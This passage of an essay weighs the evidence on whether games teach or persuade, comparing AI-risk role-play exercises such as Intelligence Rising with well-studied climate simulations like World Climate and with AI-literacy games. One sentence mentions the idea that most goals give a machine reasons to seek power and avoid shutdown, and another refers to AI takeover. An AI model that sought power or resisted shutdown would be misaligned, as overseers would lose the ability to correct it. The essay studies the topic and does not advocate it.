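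The gap doesn't prove that learning the idea changes minds, because people already worried about AI may be more likely to read about oversight. Other links in the survey were weaker. Familiarity with the idea that most goals give a machine reasons to seek power and avoid shutdown had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. A game that taught the whole vocabulary of AI safety might therefore leave most disagreements unchanged.

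Games can also change what insiders do without changing what they believe. *AGI development role playing game* gives instructions for running a game similar to Intelligence Rising, which its writer had played with members of several effective altruism groups and found "very entertaining". Publishing the instructions was a change in behaviour that asking the player for a probability might not have revealed. A security engineer at an AI company who already puts the danger at 30% might also go back to work after a game and improve the security of the company's models, which could matter more than raising a stranger's estimate from 5% to 15%.

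### Possible harms

Nobody seems to have measured whether these games do harm either. The most obvious worry is that players could conclude that nothing they do matters, since many sessions end in war or extinction, sometimes on a roll of the dice. One participant in the Warsaw wargame said it had made them sad. But others there complained that the animal organisations had been badly prepared and, rather than giving up, wanted to use such games to test strategies.

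Some people feel powerless about AI before they play. When researchers interviewed 13 people about AI's risks, participants often described its rise as inevitable and beyond their control. A host should therefore ask players, before and after the game, how much difference they think people in their position can make. If players come away thinking that AI is more dangerous and that people like them can do less about it, the game has probably done harm, even though a survey about risk alone would make it look like a success.

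Players could become overconfident, because one memorable game can feel like real experience. A player of a perfectly realistic game might be torn equally between thinking that such games end in catastrophe 30% of the time and thinking that they do so 60% of the time. The player's average estimate is then 45%. After one catastrophic ending, the odds in favour of the 60% view double, and the estimate should rise to 50%. If the player thinks there is only an even chance that the game resembles reality, the estimate should rise by about half as much. Good arguments heard during play could justify a larger change than the ending alone.

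At Harvard, the share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimates rose from 17% to 28% in about an hour, and the people who had heard only a little gained the most confidence. Kestin and Soares take the link between changed estimates and greater confidence as evidence that people had really updated their beliefs. Their interpretation is reasonable, but people can become more confident without becoming more accurate. Experts disagree widely about the size of this risk, so a newcomer who feels certain after a single event is probably more confident than the event justifies.

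Players may also come to see racing to develop AI as normal. The person playing Alphabet learned to hide dangerous research, and the person playing China learned to hide intentions. These lessons may last, because playing a role can affect how people interpret evidence.

Changing players' minds could matter a great deal if they are officials or executives. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, people were more likely to choose unsafe development when their rival had just done so. A minister who has watched every treaty collapse in a game may expect real treaties to collapse too, and so cheat first or never propose one. The American player who regretted giving up on cooperation might instead keep trying for longer next time.

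The debrief is the best chance to influence which of these lessons players keep. In the early free-form games, Avin and colleagues used it to reveal all secrets and let players dispute the facilitator's rulings, partly because they thought this helped people absorb what they had learned. A facilitator worried about normalising the race could also ask each player which of their moves they would be ashamed of in real life. Giving players the same short survey before and after the debrief would show whether it made a difference.

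## What better-studied games have shown

Researchers have studied climate games far more thoroughly than AI games, sometimes with thousands of players and occasionally with a comparison group. Climate change is a useful comparison because, as with AI risk, rivals who each gain from an activity all add to a common danger. Much of the evidence comes from World Climate, a simulation of UN climate talks that more than 42,000 people in 77 countries played between August 2015 and May 2018.

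### How World Climate works

*Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) reports a study of sessions in which players formed six delegations: the United States, the European Union, China, India, other developed nations and other developing nations. They had an hour and a half to three hours to agree on a plan to keep warming well below 2°C by 2100. The facilitator, playing a senior UN official, first explained the science and the likely results of doing nothing. Each delegation then decided when its emissions would stop growing and how fast they would fall, what it would do about its forests, and how much money it would offer or demand. After bargaining face to face, each delegation announced its pledge in a short speech.

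The facilitator types the pledges into C-ROADS, a simplified climate model that runs in about a second on a laptop, and everybody sees the resulting temperature. In the researchers' experience, the first pledges always fall short, often leading to about 3.3°C of warming. The players ask why, negotiate again once or twice, and end with a debrief. Unlike the facilitator of Intelligence Rising, the World Climate facilitator never has to judge what the players' decisions lead to.

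Much of the players' surprise comes from how carbon dioxide accumulates, which facilitators explain by comparing the atmosphere to a bathtub. Humanity emits about twice as much carbon dioxide as plants and oceans remove. If a tap adds 10 litres a minute and the drain removes 5, then after the tap is turned down to 8, the tub still gains 3 litres a minute. Players who have agreed to cut emissions slightly therefore see the concentration keep rising.

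### Results from 39 sessions

The 2018 study surveyed 2,042 players in 39 sessions, shortly before and after they played. Each measure in the table is on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect size is the change divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely people's answers vary. The study classes an effect size of 0.3 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Measure | Before | After | Effect size |
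|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that humans cause climate change | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Knowing its impacts | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Understanding how carbon dioxide accumulates | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Sense of urgency | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Hope | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Intent to act | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

These gains are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. Half the players still did not understand the bathtub at the end, even though they see it at work in every round.

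In the study, 81% of players said the game had made them more motivated to address climate change, though about half of them said "a little". The figure also relies on players judging their own change straight after an enjoyable session. Their stated intent to act, which the researchers measured before and after the session, rose by only 4 points out of 100.

Only 42% of the players returned a usable pair of surveys, but Rooney-Varga and colleagues found no sign that sessions with poor response rates had different results. They also checked whether volunteers had inflated the gains. The 44% of the sample who had to play as part of a course or programme unrelated to climate change made similar gains to those who had chosen to come. No study of an AI game has ruled out self-selection this well.

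Urgency rose most among the least worried third of players, from 0.59 to 0.69, and didn't rise at all among the most worried third. This fits the Harvard talk on AI, where newcomers changed their views more than people who already knew the arguments. But some of the rise would happen without a game, because people who score unusually low on one survey tend to score closer to average on the next. If the scores of people who hadn't played correlated at 0.8 between surveys, which is a guess, the bottom third would rise by about 0.03 anyway. Giving both surveys to a group that didn't play would have shown how large this effect is.

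### Urgency, knowledge and action

In World Climate, players whose sense of urgency rose more also reported larger increases in their intent to act. Other things being equal, a player whose gain in urgency was one standard deviation above average had a gain in intent about a third of a standard deviation above average. Growing hope had a similar but weaker link with intent. Gains in knowledge had no significant direct link with it, although many climate campaigns assume that people who know more will do more.

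Facts may still matter. Players who learned more about the impacts of climate change also became more worried about it, so knowledge may work through worry. Knowledge of impacts also started at 0.89 out of 1, which left little room for gains that could predict anything. Players who wanted to please the facilitator would probably have marked both urgency and intent higher on the second form, which would create a link between the two even if neither had changed.

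Rooney-Varga and colleagues say that the study measured intentions and that future work should check whether people follow through. They also acknowledge that the first survey might have primed players to notice certain things, and suggest comparing the game with ordinary lectures.

### Players who distrust regulation

In the United States, people who favour free markets tend to be more sceptical about climate change. Of the American players in the 2018 study, 40% opposed government regulation of markets. Before the game, 65% of those opposed knew that humans cause climate change, compared with 86% of those who favoured regulation. Afterwards the figures were 82% and 91%, so the gap had shrunk by more than half.

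The study reports that no significant differences remained on the measures where opponents of regulation had started behind, but the researchers set a very strict standard for significance because they ran 104 statistical tests. The small remaining gap in urgency, 0.77 to 0.80, would have counted as significant by the ordinary standard.

*Building Consensus for Ambitious Climate Action Through the World Climate Simulation*, a larger follow-up by Rooney-Varga, Hensel and colleagues, analysed surveys from 2,080 American players. It compared people who value individual freedom, competition and clear social ranks with people who value equality and interdependence. The first group began with less knowledge, urgency and intent, and gained more on all three. Their values also moved towards those of the second group.

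If that shift lasts, it is a remarkable result for one short game. But people who start at one end of a scale are the most likely to drift back towards the middle, even without playing a game. Players who have just spent two hours arguing about fair shares may also answer questions about fairness differently for the rest of the day.

Evidence on whether the games' effects last comes from interviews. UMass Lowell's *How participatory simulation motivates climate action* (2022) describes a study of high school and college students from disadvantaged backgrounds. Researchers invited the 39 students whose sense of urgency had risen most in four sessions, and interviewed 12 of them between two weeks and nine months later. Most or all said they had become more confident that they could make a difference and had since acted on that confidence, for example by urging other people to take climate action.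 Some strongly affected players therefore still felt the effects later, but the interviews can't show how common this was because the researchers invited nobody whose sense of urgency had stayed the same.

### A frightening game that changed few minds

Muradova and Beauvais (2025), in *Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour*, randomly assigned 1,738 people in Britain and 1,290 in the United States to one of two text games, a kind of comparison that World Climate lacks. In the climate game, players took the role of their future selves about a hundred years from now and made choices during floods, wildfires, drought, coastal erosion and food shortages. In the other, they played heroes fighting winged beasts on a fantasy island.

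People who played the climate game felt more empathic concern than those who played the fantasy game, by 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1 in Britain and 0.21 in the United States. They also felt sadder, guiltier and more helpless. But they were no more likely to believe that the climate is changing or that humans are the cause, no more supportive of climate policies, and no more willing to sign a petition. The British sample was large enough that an effect half the size of World Climate's effect on urgency would very probably have shown up.

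One result from the British study shows how easily a study without a comparison group can mislead. After playing the climate game, people said they intended to discuss climate change more often than they had said at the start, but so did the comparison group, who played a fantasy game. Everyone had read half a page about climate change before playing, which probably explains most of the increase.

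This doesn't refute the World Climate results, because the two games are very different. The text game took about 20 minutes, and people played it alone, without a facilitator or anyone to negotiate with. Every path led to a bad ending, which Muradova and Beauvais suspect made people feel hopeless. Their analysis suggests that empathy strengthened people's climate beliefs while something else about the game weakened them by a similar amount. That explanation is tentative, because the researchers could randomise which game people played but not how much empathy players felt.

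In World Climate, by contrast, players see a better pledge lower the temperature, and they become more hopeful as well as feeling more urgency. AI games vary in how clearly good decisions improve the outcome. A team in Intelligence Rising can improve the odds of its safety roll, but it can also work carefully for four hours and lose everything to one die roll, or to a war it did nothing to start. If hopelessness cancelled the text game's effect, facilitators should make sure players see what their good decisions achieved, even in a game that ends badly.

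### What players remember

A game may still be a good way to teach facts. In *"Stickier" learning through gameplay*, Pfirman, O'Garra and colleagues (2021) compared a card game about Arctic wildlife and melting sea ice with an illustrated article on the same subject. The experiment had 41 participants, and *Better retention through game-play*, a conference summary of it, reports that they were randomly assigned. Players and readers learned about equally well at first, but four weeks later the players remembered more of what had been new to them. With only about 20 people in each group, the test would usually have missed an initial difference smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations, so the two methods may have differed even at the start.

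A trial in Pakistan appears to show an even larger benefit, but it has more serious problems. In *The Design of a Board Game-Based Experiential Learning Intervention*, Qaiser, Khan and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 32 pupils from school environmental clubs into two groups. Both heard a lecture on climate change, and one group then played a board game about it. Two weeks after the first test, the game group averaged 4.0 and the lecture-only group averaged 2.4.

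The players had spent extra time on the subject, so a second lecture might have helped them just as much. The scores also came mainly from pupils rating their own understanding. The paper describes the difference as 33% higher retention, though 4.0 is 67% more than 2.4. In the game, each player has a separate thermometer and can win by cooling their own while heating an opponent's. This makes the game lively, but real countries share one climate.

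Studies of health games give some support to the idea that players remember what they learn. In *NEOGAMES*, a study of a computer game that teaches medical students to resuscitate newborn babies, players scored 24 points higher than a control group six months later. Children in a randomised trial of an obesity-prevention game, *The Kids Obesity Prevention Program*, kept their gains in knowledge for at least four weeks. Both games taught material with known right answers, which is much easier to test than a player's judgement about superhuman AI.

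A 2013 meta-analysis by the psychologist Pieter Wouters and colleagues combined the results of many studies that compared serious games with conventional teaching. Players learned more, by 0.29 standard deviations, and retained more, by 0.36. An advantage of 0.29 means that the average player did better than about 61% of the people taught conventionally. That is more impressive than a similar before-and-after gain in World Climate, because the conventionally taught group was also learning.

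The games had no significant advantage for motivation (the estimate was 0.26). This is awkward for designers, who often recommend games as motivating. It also gives hosts a reason not to treat players' excitement as proof that the game beats a good lesson.

### Whether to explain before or after play

Wouters and colleagues combined studies of games and found that games worked better alongside other teaching, over several sessions and in groups. Most AI exercises are played in teams and include other teaching in the form of a debrief, but players usually come only once. Kalèdo, a board game about nutrition covered in the review *The effectiveness of intervention with board games*, is one of the few games with evidence of changed behaviour. Children aged 11 to 14 played it for 15 to 30 minutes a week for 24 weeks, which is at most 12 hours in total, or about as long as three AI 2027 sessions.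 They ended up knowing more about nutrition and eating more vegetables than children who had received no teaching.

Bush, DeCaro and DeCaro, in *Playing a Social Dilemma Game as an Exploratory Learning Activity Before Instruction*, tested whether the order of play and explanation matters. In their game, cattle farmers share a limited supply of groundwater, and each is tempted to take too much. They randomly assigned 186 participants to three groups.

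| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore first | game | lesson | game |
| Lesson first | lesson | game | game |
| Lesson only | lesson | article | – |

People who played before the lesson best understood the social side of the problem, including how self-interest works and how each person's choices affect everyone else. They were also the most likely to connect it to real problems without being asked. People who had the lesson first found the game interesting but understood no more than those who never played. The order made no difference to how well people understood ideas, such as scarcity, that the instructions had already explained to everyone.

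For an AI exercise, this suggests letting players race before explaining race dynamics. A host who opens with half an hour on the prisoner's dilemma may be explaining in advance the lesson the game teaches best. World Climate partly follows this order, since the facilitator begins with a talk about the climate but saves the bathtub analogy until the players are wondering why their pledges failed.

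The experiment also indirectly supports debriefing, because much of a debrief consists of explaining what has just happened, although the participants heard a lesson instead of discussing their own decisions. Bush and colleagues also cite a groundwater game in Andhra Pradesh, India, that organisers followed with community education and a debrief. Local cooperation and water management improved, but the villagers received all three together, so it's unclear whether the debrief helped. The World Climate results have the same problem, because every session ended with a debrief.

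The three groups in the cattle experiment ended with the same policy preferences, whatever the order. People can evidently understand a shared danger better without changing their minds about what governments should do.

### When players grade themselves

Many games have much weaker evidence behind them. In ClimarisQ, a web and phone game, the player runs a government and must keep the scores for ecology, money and popularity above zero while extreme weather becomes more likely. Faranda, Taligrot and colleagues (2026), in *ClimarisQ*, report the answers of 77 people who chose to answer a questionnaire after playing. Respondents rated the scientific content 4.4 out of 5, but most said the game hadn't substantially changed their everyday lives. Many also said they had learned no new facts, though some of those felt they better understood how hard it is to balance the three scores.

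The evaluators had designed the game themselves, and they acknowledge the study's limits. They didn't survey players beforehand, had no comparison group, and didn't ask how long anyone had played. Most respondents were well-educated adults who already knew about climate change. The answers are useful for improving the game, but they are weak evidence of how much it teaches.

Players' assessments of their own understanding can also differ from their test results. In *Drawing a line from CO2 emissions to health*, medical students who played a game about climate and health were much more likely afterwards to say they understood the subject. They did better on a factual question about who is most vulnerable to climate change but slightly worse on one about its health effects, although that drop could be due to chance.

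### Games about everyday AI

Games that teach people about the AI they already use have been tested more than games about AI catastrophe. In one party game, three players compete to recreate a picture with an image generator, using as few words as possible. The AI fills in whatever they leave out. The prompt "CEO" tends to produce a middle-aged white man, and a request for a horse riding an astronaut produces an astronaut riding a horse.

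In *"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy through Reflections on Prompts*, Ma, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested the game with 30 adults. The share of accurate answers to questions about how image generators behave rose from 38% to 73%, an effect size of 1.25, which is more than three times World Climate's largest effect. But the questions closely followed what the game had just shown people, and the researchers graded the written answers themselves. There was no comparison group, so we don't know how people would have done after seeing the same pictures in a slideshow.

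In *Designing Transformational Games to Support Socio-ethical Reasoning about Generative AI*, Solyst, Nakigozi and colleagues (2026) studied two games with 16 teenage girls at a summer workshop. In Diversity Duel, pairs wrote very short prompts and competed to produce the most diverse picture of a group such as construction workers. Before playing, ten girls thought a set of AI pictures of doctors and nurses was good and one thought it wasn't. Afterwards, five thought a set showing executives and their assistants was good and seven thought it wasn't. The shift may be partly due to the change of pictures.

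In the second game, Secret Agent, one player secretly tried to make the group's picture less diverse. The number of girls who disagreed with the statement "Bias in AI is not harmful" rose from 7 to 13. The designers count this as progress, but they also wanted to teach that some bias is harmless and even necessary. A girl who wrongly concluded that all bias is harmful would still have given the answer they counted as progress.

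The largest of these studies is the least favourable to interactive teaching. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 605 people randomly assigned to an interactive web tutorial on AI, a plain document with the same explanations, or no tutorial. The interactive tutorials weren't games, but they let people change settings and see how an AI system responded, as a game might.

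People who used the interactive version generally improved. For example, their scores on how datasets reflect their makers' assumptions rose from 53% to 67%. But the scores of people who had received no tutorial also rose on that topic, from 46% to 58%, perhaps because the second set of questions was easier or because the first had made them think. After accounting for earlier scores, the researchers found no significant difference between the three groups. People who read the plain document improved more than those who used the interactive version on one measure, spotting what was wrong in a scenario about datasets.

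On topics they hadn't studied, the interactive group scored higher than people without a tutorial, though not significantly higher than those who had read the document. The most worrying results were on language models. Some scores on that topic fell in all three groups, yet people who had used the interactive version rated their own knowledge of AI higher than before. A game about advanced AI could easily have the same effect, since its subject is at least as unfamiliar and players have no way to discover that a confident answer is wrong.

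### What carries over to games about AI risk

The biggest difference between World Climate and an AI exercise is the model behind the game. World Climate uses C-ROADS, which closely reproduces climate records going back to 1850 and matches the projections of much larger models. Players who doubt it can change uncertain settings, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. At any plausible setting, higher emissions lead to more warming. So a player who leaves wanting lower emissions has learned something true about the climate, even if the negotiations were unrealistic.

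No AI takeover has happened, so nobody can check a model of one against real cases. People often disagree even about whether a measure, such as openness between rivals or strict rules in one country, would raise or lower the risk. An AI exercise can make a player want a particular policy, but it can't show that the policy would work outside the game.

World Climate's finding about urgency is less reassuring when applied to AI. If a game can increase people's intent to act by worrying them, even when they learn little, it could do so just as well when its designer is wrong. World Climate uses a tested model, which limits how far players' worry can depart from the evidence, but in an AI exercise the facilitator has to set that limit and may also have written the rules.

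The contrast is weaker for what players learn about negotiation, which has roughly equal support in both games. C-ROADS doesn't model how governments bargain, and a student's portrayal of India in World Climate is no better tested than a student's portrayal of China in Intelligence Rising. First-round pledges in World Climate often resemble those governments made in Paris in 2015, which is mildly encouraging, but players may have already known about those pledges.

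The lessons most likely to carry over are those that don't depend on the designer's estimates. The bathtub works because the level in anything that fills faster than it drains will keep rising. The repeated 5% roll in AI games can similarly teach players that small risks add up, though not whether 5% is the right number. People who learned about self-interest from imaginary cattle could recognise the same problem elsewhere, and there is no obvious reason why imaginary laboratories would teach it any worse.

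Games about everyday AI have the advantage over World Climate and Intelligence Rising that players can experiment on real AI systems. A player who doubts that an image generator has a default picture of a chief executive can request one and look at the result. But what players learn this way goes out of date. In their questionnaire, Ma and colleagues also asked whether image generators can write legible text and draw realistic bodies. Older models often couldn't, so a player who had learned this from an earlier game would now get the answer wrong.
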